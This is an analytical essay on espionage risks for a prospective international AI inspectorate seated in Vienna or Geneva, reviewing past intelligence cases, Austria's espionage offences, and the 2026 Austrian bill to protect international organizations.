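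The removals are somewhat encouraging for an inspectorate considering Vienna, but the DSN had warned for years before they happened. The inspectorate would be safer assuming that someone nearby is listening. It could encrypt all its traffic and use cables wherever possible, and it would not need the host's permission for either.

### Geneva: recruitment with almost no public cases

Swiss intelligence describes recruitment more fully than any other route into an organization. According to the annual report of the Swiss intelligence service NDB, *Lagebericht des Nachrichtendienstes des Bundes* (2026), most Russian intelligence staff in the country belong to the SVR, Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service. The SVR and the GRU both run networks of agents there. Their officers look for recruits at UN meetings and hold official receptions on their own premises, where they can make contact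 and recruit in a protected setting. Swiss police may see guests arrive at these receptions but can't see whom they talk to.

Few if any recent Swiss judgments or official statements describe an approach to a particular delegate or staff member in Geneva. The NDB named no individual case in its 2026 chapter on espionage. However, one conviction began in July 2019, when police in Geneva stopped a man who had false number plates, six mobile phones, a drone, a camera and a laptop. Federal prosecutors concluded that he was a Russian spy and gave him a six-month sentence the following January, without a public trial, Swissinfo reported. Messages on his phones indicated that he was a low-ranking SVR officer.

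The man in this case reportedly targeted dissidents or oligarchs who had fallen out with the Kremlin, and the case does not document the recruitment of an insider. He said he had been on a private mission. His lawyer called the conviction wrong, but nobody contested the judgment. His sentence appears to have been the first of its kind against a Russian agent in Switzerland in recent history.

A Swiss newspaper reported that a member of Switzerland's delegation to the OSCE in Vienna was suspected of giving internal documents and assessments to the Russian mission. The Swiss foreign ministry recalled him, relieved him of his duties and opened an internal inquiry, according to a Ukrainian report, UNITED24 Media's *Swiss colonel at OSCE suspended over alleged Russian espionage*. The allegation is unproven. If it is true, Russia obtained confidential OSCE material from a member state's delegate,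 whom the organization neither hires nor vets.

Few cases become public for several reasons, the most obvious of which is immunity. Swiss prosecutors investigated a Russian representative in Bern over suspected attempts to procure weapons and other dangerous goods, but he left the country before they could try him. Swissinfo reported that they obtained an arrest warrant, which police can use only if he returns. Prosecutors also need government permission to pursue political offences, including political espionage, so foreign policy can affect which cases go ahead. Even a conviction may attract little attention if there is no public hearing, as in the 2019 case.

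*Шпионские игры с иранским атомом в Женеве* (Гирко, 2016) reports that Swiss prosecutors confirmed that someone had spied on the 2015 talks on Iran's nuclear programme but could not find the culprits. Organizations probably also have reasons to keep quiet about spying, since a public case can embarrass them and upset a member state. The absence of court cases is therefore very weak evidence about how often intelligence officers approach staff in Geneva.

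A Dutch case shows more clearly how recruitment works, although its target was not an international organization. In December 2020 the AIVD (2020) exposed an SVR officer who worked at the Russian embassy in The Hague as an accredited diplomat. He had built a substantial network of current and former employees of Dutch high-tech companies, and some of his contacts received money. Two Russian officers had to leave the country. An AI inspectorate would hire from the same kind of companies, so an officer could start cultivating a source years before that person became an inspector.

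A seat in Geneva would place the inspectorate's staff among intelligence officers who already have posts there and ordinary reasons to meet them. Banning these meetings would be impractical because inspectors have to talk to member states. The inspectorate could instead require staff to report contacts with missions, and make it easy for them to report an approach without risking their careers. It would also need a way to pass those reports to Swiss counterintelligence.

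### How much a remote seat would have helped

A remote seat, meaning one in a town with few or no foreign missions, would have offered the most protection where intelligence officers relied on diplomatic posts or buildings in the city.

| Case | Did it depend on officers posted in the city? | Likely effect of a remote seat |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW, The Hague, 2018 | No, the team travelled there | Little, though strangers might be easier to notice |
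| International Criminal Court, The Hague, 2022 | No, the officer applied for an internship | None |
| Antennas, Vienna, 2026 | Yes, on embassy staff and diplomatic buildings | Uncertain, because satellite signals cover wide areas |
| Recruitment, Geneva | Mostly | Fewer chances to meet staff, but no complete protection |

Recruitment would be harder in a town without a Russian mission, because Russian services still rely heavily on having handlers, the officers who run sources, nearby. The NDB expects the services to keep recruiting online from Russia but also to keep meeting people in person. Sources tend to trust a handler they have met more than an online contact, who usually does not show his face. A handler would need a reason to visit the town, and repeated visits could attract attention. The benefit would shrink if member states opened missions beside the inspectorate. Inspectors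 also travel, and an officer could approach them at a conference in Geneva instead.

Austria's security report predicted that Vienna would remain an organizational hub for Russian intelligence unless the high number of Russian diplomats there changed, according to a question published by the Austrian Parliament. A remote seat would put some distance between the inspectorate and that hub, but it might do nothing against satellite interception if it lay within the area covered by the same signal.

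Distance also does not protect against attacks over the internet. In March 2026 the AIVD warned of a worldwide campaign by Russian state hackers to get into Signal and WhatsApp accounts. In October the AIVD and the MIVD predicted a strong increase in Chinese attacks through vulnerable edge devices, the equipment that connects a network to the internet. The NDB describes state hackers sending targets emails tailored to their work, such as an invitation to a conference in their field, which an inspector could open anywhere.

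A remote host might also lack an intelligence service able to stop operations like the two in The Hague. In 2018 the MIVD had to find a car before its occupants broke into the network, and in 2022 the AIVD had to detect a false identity that had taken years to build. Stopping the first operation also required British and Swiss cooperation. Foreign services share intelligence only with a host they trust to keep it secret. That trust has been a particular concern in Vienna since prosecutors accused Egisto Ott, a former Austrian intelligence officer, of spying for Russia.

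## What Austrian espionage law punishes today

Austria has two main espionage offences. Section 256 of the Criminal Code covers secret intelligence services that work to Austria's detriment, and section 319 covers foreign military intelligence services on Austrian soil, whatever their target. Neither mentions international organizations as victims. An officer of a civilian intelligence service who obtains IAEA documents in Vienna therefore commits an espionage offence only if a court accepts that this also harms Austria. Laws against bribery, hacking and other general crimes may still apply.

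Austrian law punishes more than spying against Austria, though news reports often reduce it to that. According to Vindobona's *Is the End of Vienna as a “Spy Haven” in Sight?* (2026), for example, anyone who spied on the UN or the OSCE from Vienna went unpunished. That is fairly accurate about practice, since Austrian courts have convicted very few spies of any kind, but it leaves out section 319 and the general crimes. The meaning of "detriment" is also unsettled, since the justice ministry took the view in December 2024 that spying on an organization can harm Austria too.

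### Section 256: a secret service to Austria's detriment

Section 256 applies to anyone who sets up, runs or in any way supports a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria". The penalty has been six months to five years in prison since 1 December 2021, according to JUSLINE's *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs*. The 2021 amendment only raised the penalty, as the justice minister, Alma Zadić, told parliament (Zadić 2023). The earlier maximum was no more than three years, since courts classed the offence in 1982 and 1999 rulings as a *Vergehen*, a lesser offence punishable by up to three years in prison.

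The code defines neither "espionage" nor "secret intelligence service". According to *IKS-Elemente der Spionageprävention im Innenministerium, Verteidigungsministerium und Außenministerium* (2026), a report by Austria's court of audit (Rechnungshof Österreich), the interior, defence and foreign ministries share a working definition of espionage as obtaining unknown, protected information by intelligence methods. In two leading cases the service belonged to a foreign state, so the rulings do not show how small or informal a network can be and still count as a secret intelligence service.

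The first of these cases concerned a police officer in Vienna's state police who helped Romanian intelligence from 1975 to 1980. He told the Romanians whether his colleagues were investigating them, described security systems at embassies and reported on a couple who looked after Romanian refugees. He argued on appeal that he had passed on no serious secrets, but the Supreme Court held in OGH (1982) that section 256 does not require a state secret. The information need only harm Austria's "concrete and vital interests", and even facts that are not secret can do so once a foreign service has compiled and analysed them. The court reduced his sentence from two years to 15 months but refused to suspend it.

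In the second case, OGH (1999), prosecutors accused a former third secretary at the Czechoslovak embassy of running a source in Vienna in the late 1980s. The source was a sexton at the Karlskirche who reported on Czech emigrants and the Austrians who helped them, and the diplomat allegedly sent the reports to Prague in the diplomatic mail. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court dismissed the prosecutors' complaint about the judge's instructions to the jurors. Under those instructions, even occasional work for a service counts as support. The defendant also needs only conditional intent, which means seriously thinking the harm possible and accepting it.

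Following a legal commentary, the judge also told the jurors that the existence of the service must be detrimental to Austria, but that each item of information need not be. On this reading, a person who gave IAEA papers to a service that also spies on Austria could be guilty even if the papers had nothing to do with Austria. In the 1982 ruling, the court looked at the information instead, but it said only that harmful information is sufficient, so the two approaches may be compatible. Neither case involved an international organization, and the Supreme Court did not decide in 1999 how far the commentary's reading goes.

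### The dispute over "detriment"

The DSN and the Abwehramt, the army's counterintelligence office, told the court of audit (Rechnungshof Österreich) that prosecutors had read "detriment" too narrowly and that investigations had ended as a result. In December 2024 the justice ministry issued a decree with its own interpretation, which the court summarized. The ministry started from the "concrete and vital interests" of the case law and reasoned that a foreign service can harm them by doing something that damages, or is likely to damage, Austria's political, military or economic relations with other countries. Spying from Austria on another EU member could be an example.

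The ministry's argument about organizations relied on Austria's reputation. If foreign services target organizations based in Austria, the country looks less safe as a seat. Existing organizations might leave and new ones might go elsewhere, and Austria would lose influence, jobs and income. An AI inspectorate in Vienna would fit this reasoning well, because it would be the kind of new organization that Austria might otherwise lose.

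The decree does not bind the courts, however, and the ministry wrote only that such spying *may* qualify, depending on the circumstances. A judge could object that one stolen document is unlikely to drive an organization out of Vienna. If a slight risk to Austria's reputation were enough, almost any spying in the country would count as harming Austria, and the words "to the detriment" would hardly limit the offence. A defence lawyer could also cite Zadić (2024), who told parliament in May of the same year that a planned reform aimed to make spying on international organizations punishable. This suggests that the ministry did not think section 256 already covered it. An inspectorate should therefore not count on the decree unless the courts accept its reasoning.

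Prosecutors have rarely won convictions under section 256. They registered 114 cases between January 2002 and May 2023, according to Zadić. In about the same period, courts convicted three people, in 2004, 2020 and 2021, and acquitted one, in 2010. That is one conviction for every 38 cases, although Vienna may have 20 to 80 officers from Russia alone. All three people convicted were Austrian citizens. Immunity probably explains part of this pattern, but three convictions are too few to prove it. In May 2023 prosecutors had seven investigations open, involving 23 people. By July 2024 they had four, along with a trial of three Turkish citizens, according to a further reply by the justice minister (Zadić, 2024).

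### Section 319: foreign military intelligence in Austria

Section 319 applies to anyone who, in Austria, sets up, runs or in any way supports a military intelligence service for a foreign power or an intergovernmental body, whether or not Austria is harmed. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, and the wording has not changed since 1 January 1975, according to JUSLINE's *§ 319 StGB Militärischer Nachrichtendienst für einen fremden Staat*. The section mentions intergovernmental bodies only as possible employers of spies, but it can also protect them because it applies regardless of whom the service targets.

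The text leaves open whether "military" describes the service or the information it collects. The government's programme for 2025 to 2029 supports the first reading, since it includes a plan to extend section 319 to civilian services. On that reading, section 319 would cover an officer of the GRU, a military service, who recruited an IAEA employee in Vienna, but not an officer of the civilian SVR who recruited the same employee for the same documents. On the second reading, the subject of the documents would matter, so plans for inspecting a military computing site might qualify while those for a commercial one might not.

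The offence also has a geographical limit. A gesetzefinden.at summary of an older Austrian ruling describes a foreigner living in Austria whom German prosecutors had charged with spying against West Germany for 16 years. According to the summary, his alleged conduct was not a crime in Austria, because spying on another state was not an offence and nothing in the file showed that he had been active on Austrian soil. The charge did not justify banning him from the country either. Section 319 would probably not apply to an inspector who sold documents during a mission abroad unless some of the spying took place in Austria.

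It is unclear how often prosecutors have used section 319. In its replies to parliament in 2023 and 2024, the justice ministry counted only cases under section 256. The complaints from the DSN and the Abwehramt also concerned section 256, and public debate has mostly treated spying on organizations as legal, which suggests that section 319 has played a small part in practice. Its maximum sentence is two years, so it may also deter less than section 256.

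### State secrets, hacking and bribery

The provisions on state secrets add little for an international organization. Sections 252 and 253 cover betraying and disclosing such secrets. Section 254 punishes anyone who obtains or withholds one in order to give it to a foreign power, an intergovernmental body or the public with six months to five years in prison, according to JUSLINE's *§ 254 StGB Ausspähung von Staatsgeheimnissen*. JUSLINE's *§ 255 StGB Begriff des Staatsgeheimnisses* limits state secrets to matters known to a small circle that must stay secret to avoid serious harm to Austria's defence or foreign relations.

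Foreign relations include Austria's relations with intergovernmental bodies, so a confidential Austrian paper on negotiations with the IAEA could be a state secret. An IAEA inspection plan for another country would rarely be one. An AI inspectorate would also be an intergovernmental body, so an Austrian official who gave it secret information about a defence project could be guilty of betraying a state secret under section 252. Someone who obtained the information in order to pass it on, but had not yet done so, could be guilty under section 254.

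General criminal offences protect organizations better because they do not require harm to Austria. Rechnungshof Österreich lists three that apply to cyber espionage: unlawful access to a computer system (section 118a), unlawful interception of data (section 119a) and misuse of programs or passwords (section 126c). Parlament's *Auswertung Verfahrensautomation Justiz* also lists misuse of recording or listening devices (section 120) and spying out business secrets (section 123). The criminal code counts people who do administrative work for an international organization as public officials, so its provisions on giving and taking bribes can apply when a spy pays an inspector.

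However, these offences punish particular methods, which a careful spy may avoid. An inspector who is allowed to open the files could pass them on out of conviction, without taking a bribe or breaking into a computer. An AI inspectorate would also hold business secrets from foreign companies. Section 124 punishes spying out business secrets for the benefit of another country, but a Supreme Court ruling published by JUSLINE describes its purpose as punishing economic treason to Austria's detriment. The section may therefore not help an American or Chinese company whose AI model leaks from an office in Vienna. Section 123 is the more likely basis for a prosecution.

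### Four invented cases

In this example, a foreign intelligence officer with diplomatic immunity pays an IAEA employee for copies of a plan to inspect a third country. A private courier carries the copies across Vienna, and a technician in a rented flat intercepts the agency's calls. All four know they are working for a foreign service.

All four run or support the service, so each could be guilty under section 256 if a court finds harm to Austria, and under section 319 if the service is military. They differ in the other offences they commit and in whether Austria can try them.

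| Person | Other likely offences | Can Austria try the person? |
|---|---|---|
| Officer with diplomatic immunity | Giving a bribe | Only if the sending state waives immunity, or possibly after the posting |
| IAEA employee | Taking a bribe, perhaps misuse of passwords | Usually, but for senior staff only if the IAEA lifts immunity |
| Private courier | Perhaps helping with the bribery | Yes |
| Technician | Interception of data, misuse of listening devices | Yes |

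The officer has the best legal protection and the largest role. Prosecutors follow special rules for suspects with immunity, including a 2013 justice ministry decree that Zadić cited. After the posting ends, Article 39 of the 1961 Vienna Convention preserves immunity only for acts the diplomat performed as part of his or her functions, and it is debatable whether these include bribing a source. The Czechoslovak third secretary left his post in 1990 and stood trial in Vienna in 1998, so such a prosecution is possible. But the state he had served no longer existed, and the Supreme Court's ruling did not discuss immunity. A serving officer's government would be more likely to object, and the officer would have to return to Austria or be caught abroad.

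In the employee's case, getting evidence may be harder than overcoming immunity. Because the IAEA's offices and archives are inviolable, prosecutors would need it to hand over records and let colleagues testify. An organization that wanted to avoid publicity could dismiss the employee without helping prosecutors. An AI inspectorate could reduce this risk by deciding in advance when it would lift immunity and share evidence.

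The courier is the easiest person for Austria to try. The words "in any way" cover carrying an envelope, and a single delivery may be enough. The courier would probably claim to have known nothing, and prosecutors would have to show at least conditional intent. Someone who honestly believed the envelope held business papers would commit neither espionage offence.

A visitor might also claim immunity as a government's envoy, and it can be hard to establish who qualifies. In OGH (1998), a Syrian visitor had a mandate from his prime minister to discuss the tobacco industry with the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) in Vienna. UNIDO indicated that the contacts had not been official, but Vienna's higher regional court considered them official business. Such disputes would be easier to settle if an inspectorate kept a current list of visitors on official business.

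The technician's case depends less on politics, because the interception offences apply whoever the victim is. They may not cover every technique, however. A device attached to the organization's network is more clearly covered than a dish that receives a satellite signal. If the technician worked at an embassy instead of in a rented flat, immunity would block the trial, as it did for the three Russian embassy employees in April 2026.

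### Where the limit came from

The limit is older than the present Criminal Code, which parliament adopted in 1974. The justice ministry's decree cites a Supreme Court ruling from 1956 on harm to Austria's interests. The old code also had a separate provision on military intelligence, section 310a, which closely resembles today's section 319. In OGH (1972), the Supreme Court said the provision's only purpose was to stop foreign military services from carrying out unwanted activities on Austrian territory that were not directed against Austria. The 1974 code kept the two offences separate. It placed section 256 in its chapter on treason, which helps explain why the offence depends on harm to Austria.

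The division suited a country that had declared permanent neutrality in 1955 and lay between the two Cold War blocs. A neutral state has a reason to keep foreign military intelligence services off its territory, whichever side they serve. It has less reason to punish a Soviet agent for spying on West Germany, or an American one for spying on Hungary, because each prosecution would help one side against the other.

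Austrian courts took the same approach when foreign prosecutors asked for help with cases of spying between other countries. In OGH (1994), the Supreme Court ruled that Austria could not give legal assistance in cases of intelligence activity, because such activity was a political offence or connected with one. For a similar reason, the man charged with spying on West Germany could not be extradited. Both rulings predate the European arrest warrant, so Austria's position towards other EU countries may have changed.

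Vienna's role as a meeting place was another argument for the narrow law. Governments that distrusted each other could send delegations there without worrying that Austria would arrest their contacts at a rival's request. An organization with members from both blocs could also trust a host that did not use its criminal law to take sides. An AI inspectorate that included the United States and China might still value this restraint.

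The argument was always weaker than it looked, because immunity already protected accredited delegates. The narrow law mainly helped people without immunity, such as couriers, paid sources and intelligence officers posing as businessmen. In its decree, the justice ministry now cites Vienna's appeal to international organizations as a reason to prosecute, since they may avoid a city where others can spy on them freely.

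The argument from reciprocity was that Austria gained little by protecting the secrets of states that did not protect Austria's, and that doing so might invite retaliation against Austrians abroad. This makes some sense between states, each of which can punish spying against itself. But an international organization has no criminal law, police or prisons, so it has to rely on its host and its members. Neutrality does not justify the gap very well either, because a host that punished anyone who spied on the IAEA, whichever government had sent them, would not be taking sides between the agency's members.

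### How the reform failed in 2024

In March 2023 Stephanie Krisper, an opposition member of parliament, proposed a short amendment extending section 256 to intelligence services that work to the detriment of "a foreign state or an international organization" as well as Austria, with the same penalty (Parlamentsdirektion, *Textgegenüberstellung zum Initiativantrag*, 2023). Her wording would have closed the gap for the IAEA. It would also have protected every foreign state, so a person in Vienna who helped a Western service spy on Russia could have gone to prison. In July 2023 the justice ministry was still examining its own reform and discussing it with other ministries.

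The arrest of Egisto Ott in spring 2024 put pressure on the government. In April, Zadić complained that other countries had long seen Austria as an "island of the blessed" for intelligence services and that gaps in the law let them spy with impunity, according to Newsday (2024). She wanted to protect "friendly states" and organizations based in Austria. This would have avoided the broadest effect of Krisper's wording, but Austria, a neutral country, would have had to decide which states counted as friendly. In replies to parliament in May and August, the ministry stated a broader aim, covering international organizations and "other states".

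Zadić belonged to the Greens, the junior partner in a coalition with the conservative Austrian People's Party (ÖVP). The ÖVP's interior minister, Gerhard Karner, agreed that spies should face tougher penalties but renewed his demand for powers to monitor messenger services, which the Greens resisted. According to Vindobona, the reform failed because the ÖVP insisted on linking it to those powers.

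The two subjects overlapped. A draft surveillance law published by the Austrian parliament would have let the authorities monitor messages to prevent offences under section 256, as well as attacks on the constitutional order that carried a maximum sentence of at least ten years. Broadening section 256 would therefore have allowed surveillance in more cases. For the ÖVP, a new offence was of limited use if investigators could not read suspects' messages. The Greens had reason to fear that agreeing to one change would make the other more far-reaching.

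Officials from the justice, interior, foreign and defence ministries met in April 2024, and the coalition partners were still negotiating in May. Krisper and her colleagues then asked when the ministry would publish a draft and when a bill would reach parliament. Zadić replied in August that her ministry and the foreign ministry were still working out which measures were suitable, but gave no date. The coalition lost its majority in the September 2024 election, and the decree on "detriment" followed in December, under a caretaker government. In summer 2025 the ÖVP got its surveillance powers with the votes of the Social Democrats and the liberal NEOS. This removed the main obstacle to the 2026 bill.

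## Austria's 2026 bill to protect international organizations

On 11 November 2026 the Austrian government presented a bill that would make it a crime to spy on the EU or on international organizations seated in Austria, with a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors would no longer have to show that such spying also harmed Austria, or that a military service was behind it. The maximum sentence for spying against Austria itself would double to ten years. Parliament has not yet approved the bill. Accredited diplomats would keep their immunity, so the change would mainly affect an organization's staff, paid sources and helpers.

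### Where the bill stands

Each of the three coalition parties sent a member of the government to the presentation: foreign minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger (NEOS), interior minister Gerhard Karner (the conservative ÖVP) and state secretary Jörg Leichtfried (the Social Democratic SPÖ). News.at reported that the bill was going out for *Begutachtung*, a consultation in which courts, professional bodies and the public can comment before the government sends a final version to parliament. The text was public by 13 November, when the Freedom Party (FPÖ), the largest opposition party, complained in *Das geplante Spionagegesetz ist ein Anschlag auf die Rede-, Äußerungs- und Pressefreiheit* (2026) that the government had released it late.

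The bill appears to have gone no further by early December 2026. Consultations in Austria usually last about six weeks, so parliament is unlikely to vote before 2027, and the government may still change the wording. The coalition has a majority in the National Council, the main chamber, so it can pass the bill without the opposition if it stays united. The new offences would apply only to acts committed after they took effect. If an intelligence officer recruits an IAEA employee this winter and the employee stops spying before the offences take effect, Austria can try the employee only under today's law.

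The coalition took at least eight months to agree. Vindobona dates the justice ministry's draft to 9 March 2026, while News.at's *Spionagegesetz lässt auf sich warten* (2026) says the ministry submitted it in April. The March version was probably an internal draft that the press obtained a few weeks later. The parties were still negotiating in August. Government sources told the news agency APA that the bill depended on a new version of the military powers act, which the ÖVP-led defence ministry had sent to its partners a year earlier to modernize the intelligence services' work. The defence ministry gave a vague answer when APA asked about the link.

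The 2024 reform failed because it was similarly linked to another law, but this time the parties agreed. On 7 October, Heute's *Wegwerf-Agenten* (2026) reported that the package was close to being presented after long negotiations. It is unclear whether the ÖVP still expects the military powers act in return. If it does, that could delay the vote.

### Penalties and new offences

ABC News' *Austria tightens laws against spying to protect the international organizations it hosts* (2026) and News.at describe the main changes, which the table compares with current law.

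| Conduct | Today | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Spying to Austria's detriment (section 256) | Six months to five years | Up to ten years |
| Spying on the EU or an organization seated in Austria (new section 319a) | No separate offence | Up to five years |
| Recruiting an agent | No separate offence, though it may count as supporting a service | Separate offence |
| Being recruited as an agent | No separate offence | Separate offence |
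| Cybercrime connected with foreign services | General penalties for hacking and interception | Higher penalties |

The maximum sentence also affects how long prosecutors have to bring a case. Under section 57 of the Criminal Code, they generally have five years for offences with a maximum sentence of five years, and ten years for those with a maximum of ten. If an inspector sold the names of informants in 2029 and counterintelligence discovered it in 2035, prosecutors could be too late to charge the inspector with spying on the organization but still in time to charge them with spying against Austria. Moles can stay hidden for longer than five years, so an AI inspectorate would have reason to ask for a longer period.

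The recruitment offences respond to what Leichtfried called "throwaway agents", people whom a foreign service hires for a single job, such as photographing a facility. Services often find them on social media and pay them for small tasks, according to the SPÖ's *Spione müssen mit der vollen Härte des Rechtsstaats rechnen* (2026), which says the bill would also punish sabotage for foreign powers.

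These offences would mainly help an international organization by letting police arrest a source before any documents leave the building, because agreeing to work for a foreign service would already be a crime. Police would need evidence of the agreement, however, and a spoken agreement leaves little. Leichtfried also said that throwaway agents often do not know why they are doing something or for whom. Austrian criminal law normally requires intent, so those who do not know may escape conviction. The offences would work better against people who took money despite suspecting the truth.

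The higher penalties for cybercrime could affect a team that parks a car full of equipment beside an organization's building, as the GRU did in The Hague in 2018, if its members have no immunity. They would have little effect on a hacker in Moscow or Beijing, whom Austrian police cannot reach.

### A wider meaning of "detriment"

The present section 256 does not define "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria". According to FPÖ's *Nicht echte Spione, sondern Oppositionelle, Aufdecker, Regierungs-und EU-Kritiker* (2026), the bill would define the phrase to cover acts capable of endangering Austria's "reputation", "security", "prosperity" or "other concrete and significant interests".

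The same words were in the spring draft. On 10 April an FPÖ politician, Spanring (2026), read them out from a newspaper article in the Federal Council, parliament's second chamber. The coalition therefore seems not to have changed the core of the definition during its negotiations. Section 319a was also in the March draft, and Vindobona described it as the provision meant to close the gap for international organizations. The recruitment offences may have been added later, or the press may have ignored them in the spring.

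The new definition would lower the threshold in several ways. Supreme Court rulings require harm to "concrete and vital" interests, and the bill would replace "vital" with "significant". It would also name reputation and prosperity, which are much easier to damage than military security. An act would only need to be capable of creating a danger, so prosecutors would not have to prove actual damage. Spanring objected to this last change in particular, but it may matter less than he suggested, because the existing rulings do not clearly require such proof either.

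Including reputation would give a legal basis to the reasoning in the justice ministry's 2024 decree. Meinl-Reisinger similarly said when she presented the bill that espionage threatened above all Austria's reputation as a seat of the UN and more than 40 international organizations, ABC News reported. If a court accepted this reasoning, spying on the IAEA could count as spying against Austria and carry up to ten years in prison instead of five.

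A defence lawyer would reply that parliament would have little reason to create a separate offence with half the penalty if section 256 already covered every such case. This argument is strong, and courts would probably apply section 319a to most spying on organizations. They might keep section 256 for cases with serious consequences for Austria, such as a leak that led an inspectorate to leave Vienna.

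The choice of section could also affect surveillance. If the 2025 law on monitoring messages covers section 256, as an earlier draft did, and the bill does not add section 319a to it, investigators could read a suspect's messages in a case of spying against Austria but not in a case of spying on the IAEA. They would then have a reason to describe a case as harm to Austria's reputation, even if the victim was the organization.

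### What section 319a would cover

As the FPÖ quotes it, section 319a punishes a "secret intelligence service or another secret service" that works to the detriment of the EU's institutions or other bodies. The maximum sentence is five years, as it is for spying on international organizations seated in Austria.

The new section would also close the probable gap in section 319 for civilian services, so it would no longer matter whether an IAEA employee sold documents to the GRU or to the SVR. This may be the most useful part of the bill for the inspectorate, because a foreign government interested in AI could easily use a civilian service to spy on it.

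The SPÖ describes the protection as covering EU institutions based in Austria, but the wording quoted by the FPÖ contains no such limit. On the broader reading, someone in Vienna who helped a foreign service spy on the European Commission in Brussels could go to prison. An inspectorate with members outside Europe might notice an imbalance, because the EU, which could be a party to the same AI agreement, would have its own protection in Austrian law, while China and the United States would not.

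The government's descriptions of the bill do not mention foreign states as victims. In March 2023, Krisper's *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Bundesgesetz vom 23. Jänner 1974* had proposed protecting them too. Leaving them out spares a neutral country from prosecuting spying between rivals, but it also leaves delegations exposed. A national mission is not part of the organization to which it is accredited, so if an interpreter sold a delegation's negotiating position, prosecutors would have to argue that the organization itself had been harmed. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, in *Austria Is Preparing a Major Reform of Its Anti-Espionage Legislation* (2026), listed surveillance of foreign diplomats and opposition figures among the activities that Austrian law failed to punish, and Section 319a would apparently do little about either.

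Spying outside Austria may be another gap. Section 64 of the Criminal Code lets Austrian courts try offences under section 256 wherever they take place. Unless the bill extends this rule to section 319a, an inspector who sold information during a mission to Asia might not face trial in Austria.

The FPÖ points out that the new section 319a lacks the words "for a foreign power". Section 319 contains them, but the present section 256, as published by JUSLINE, does not. The omission could help an AI inspectorate, because its opponents would include companies as well as states. A developer that wanted to know the date of an inspection could hire a private intelligence firm, which might fall under section 319a if a court accepted that it was a "secret service".

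### The four cases under the bill

Today, the diplomat, the IAEA employee, the courier and the technician in the previous section's invented cases would not commit an espionage offence if they worked for a civilian service and the harm to Austria was too slight for section 256. They could still be guilty of bribery or interception. Under the bill, all four would commit an espionage offence, because losing a secret inspection plan clearly harms the IAEA.

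| Person | Espionage offences under the bill | Would the outcome change? |
|---|---|---|
| Officer with diplomatic immunity | Section 319a and recruiting an agent | Hardly, as long as immunity lasts |
| IAEA employee | Section 319a and being recruited | Yes, but for senior staff only if the IAEA lifts immunity |
| Private courier | Section 319a | Yes |
| Technician | Section 319a, with higher penalties for interception | Somewhat, because interception is already a crime |

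The bill would affect employees most. An employee who hands over files because of their beliefs may face no trial today, but under the bill could go to prison for up to five years, and prosecutors would not have to trace a payment. Prosecutors would still depend on the IAEA for evidence.

The courier could face a charge of espionage instead of helping with bribery, but could still claim ignorance. That claim might be true if the courier was hired through a social media account.

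Because section 319a does not depend on the method of spying, a technician who ran a satellite dish for a foreign service would count as supporting that service, even if the interception offences did not cover the dish. Immunity would still protect a technician on an embassy's staff.

The officer would still go home, but Austria would have a firmer basis for asking the sending state to waive immunity, because it could name a crime that did not depend on harm to Austria. If the state refused, the foreign ministry could cite the same crime as a reason for expulsion. The practical gain is small, because the ministry has expelled officers without it. A former officer who returned to Austria after the posting would run a greater risk of prosecution than today.

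The bill could also affect officers indirectly, by making sources harder to recruit. This effect depends on whether sources expect to be caught, and a longer maximum sentence will deter few people if convictions remain as rare as under section 256. If the DSN is right that the narrow reading of "detriment" ended investigations, convictions should rise once the bill takes effect.

### Would a new organization be covered at once?

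The bill would probably cover an AI inspectorate if it were an international organization with its seat in Austria. News.at describes a general category and mentions no list of protected bodies, so parliament would not have to amend the law each time an organization arrived. The inspectorate could fall outside the category, depending on how states set it up.

A new body often starts work before its founding treaty takes effect. The CTBTO in Vienna is still formally a preparatory commission, because the test-ban treaty has never entered into force. The OSCE has no founding treaty that makes it an organization under international law, so Austria gave it legal status through an Austrian statute. The government clearly intends to protect established bodies like these. It is harder to predict how a court would treat a small AI secretariat with rented offices in Vienna but no headquarters agreement.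 Austrian judges are not allowed to extend a criminal offence by analogy, so any doubt would favour the accused. States might also create the inspectorate as a network of national institutes or a private foundation, and neither would normally count as an international organization.

It is also unclear whether a branch would meet the seat requirement. If the inspectorate had its headquarters in Geneva and a data centre near Vienna, section 319a might not apply to someone who spied on the data centre.

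A foreign service may start looking for sources as soon as states begin to negotiate, which makes the period before the seat agreement particularly sensitive. Prosecutors could draw on the 1999 case about the Czechoslovak diplomat, in which the judge's instructions treated the harm done by the service as a whole as decisive. If courts read section 319a the same way, a person who agreed in 2027 to spy on a future inspectorate would already be supporting a service that spied on the IAEA. No court has ruled on this, and an inspectorate could avoid the question by settling its legal status with Austria before hiring anyone.

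### Objections and replies

The FPÖ mainly objects that the wording is too vague. Its justice spokesman, Harald Stefan, argues that "reputation" and "prosperity" have no definite meaning and that the constitution requires criminal laws to be precise. The party also criticizes the explanatory notes, which mention sabotage, disinformation campaigns and targeted influence on decision-makers in politics and business. According to the notes, section 256 may apply to false reports spread in an organized way and with manipulative intent.

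Michael Schilchegger, the party's spokesman on the constitution, fears that a government could use this against its critics. He recalls that in September 2025 the interior ministry accused the FPÖ of a disinformation campaign after the party warned that data on about 35,000 police officers had leaked. He says the newspaper Falter later confirmed the leak. Stefan adds that people who criticized the government's Covid-19 measures would have faced up to ten years in prison under such a law.

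These examples overstate the danger. Section 256 applies only to people who set up, run or support a secret intelligence service, so spreading a false or unwelcome claim would not be enough to break it. A politician who criticizes the EU on Facebook, as in the example Spanring gave in April, does none of these things. The notes also refer to organized and manipulative conduct, and they do not bind the courts. According to NEOS (2026), the government wants the law to cover more than stolen documents because Russian networks combine espionage with other methods, including targeted disinformation.

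The objection is more convincing for journalists and people who expose wrongdoing. Stefan describes a private research group that investigates corruption in the EU. Its work could harm an EU institution, and its methods and sources would be secret. Section 319a does not require a foreign power, so whether it covered the group would depend on whether a court considered the group a "secret service". A conviction seems unlikely, because the group would intend to publish its findings and the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression. But an investigation could still harm the group, since police might search its offices and identify its sources.

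Reporters who deal with foreign intelligence services run a greater risk because they sometimes exchange information with these contacts, which a prosecutor could describe as support. Stefan also warns that citizens who research ministries or EU bodies could attract attention merely for assuming that their findings might be useful to a foreign service.

This dispute would matter to an AI inspectorate, because its staff might also want to expose its mistakes. An employee who told a newspaper that inspectors had ignored a dangerous AI system would damage the organization's reputation. The government could reduce the risk to whistleblowers without weakening the bill much, for example by exempting disclosures made in the public interest. It could also limit section 319a to services that work for a state or a paying client, which would still cover private spies.

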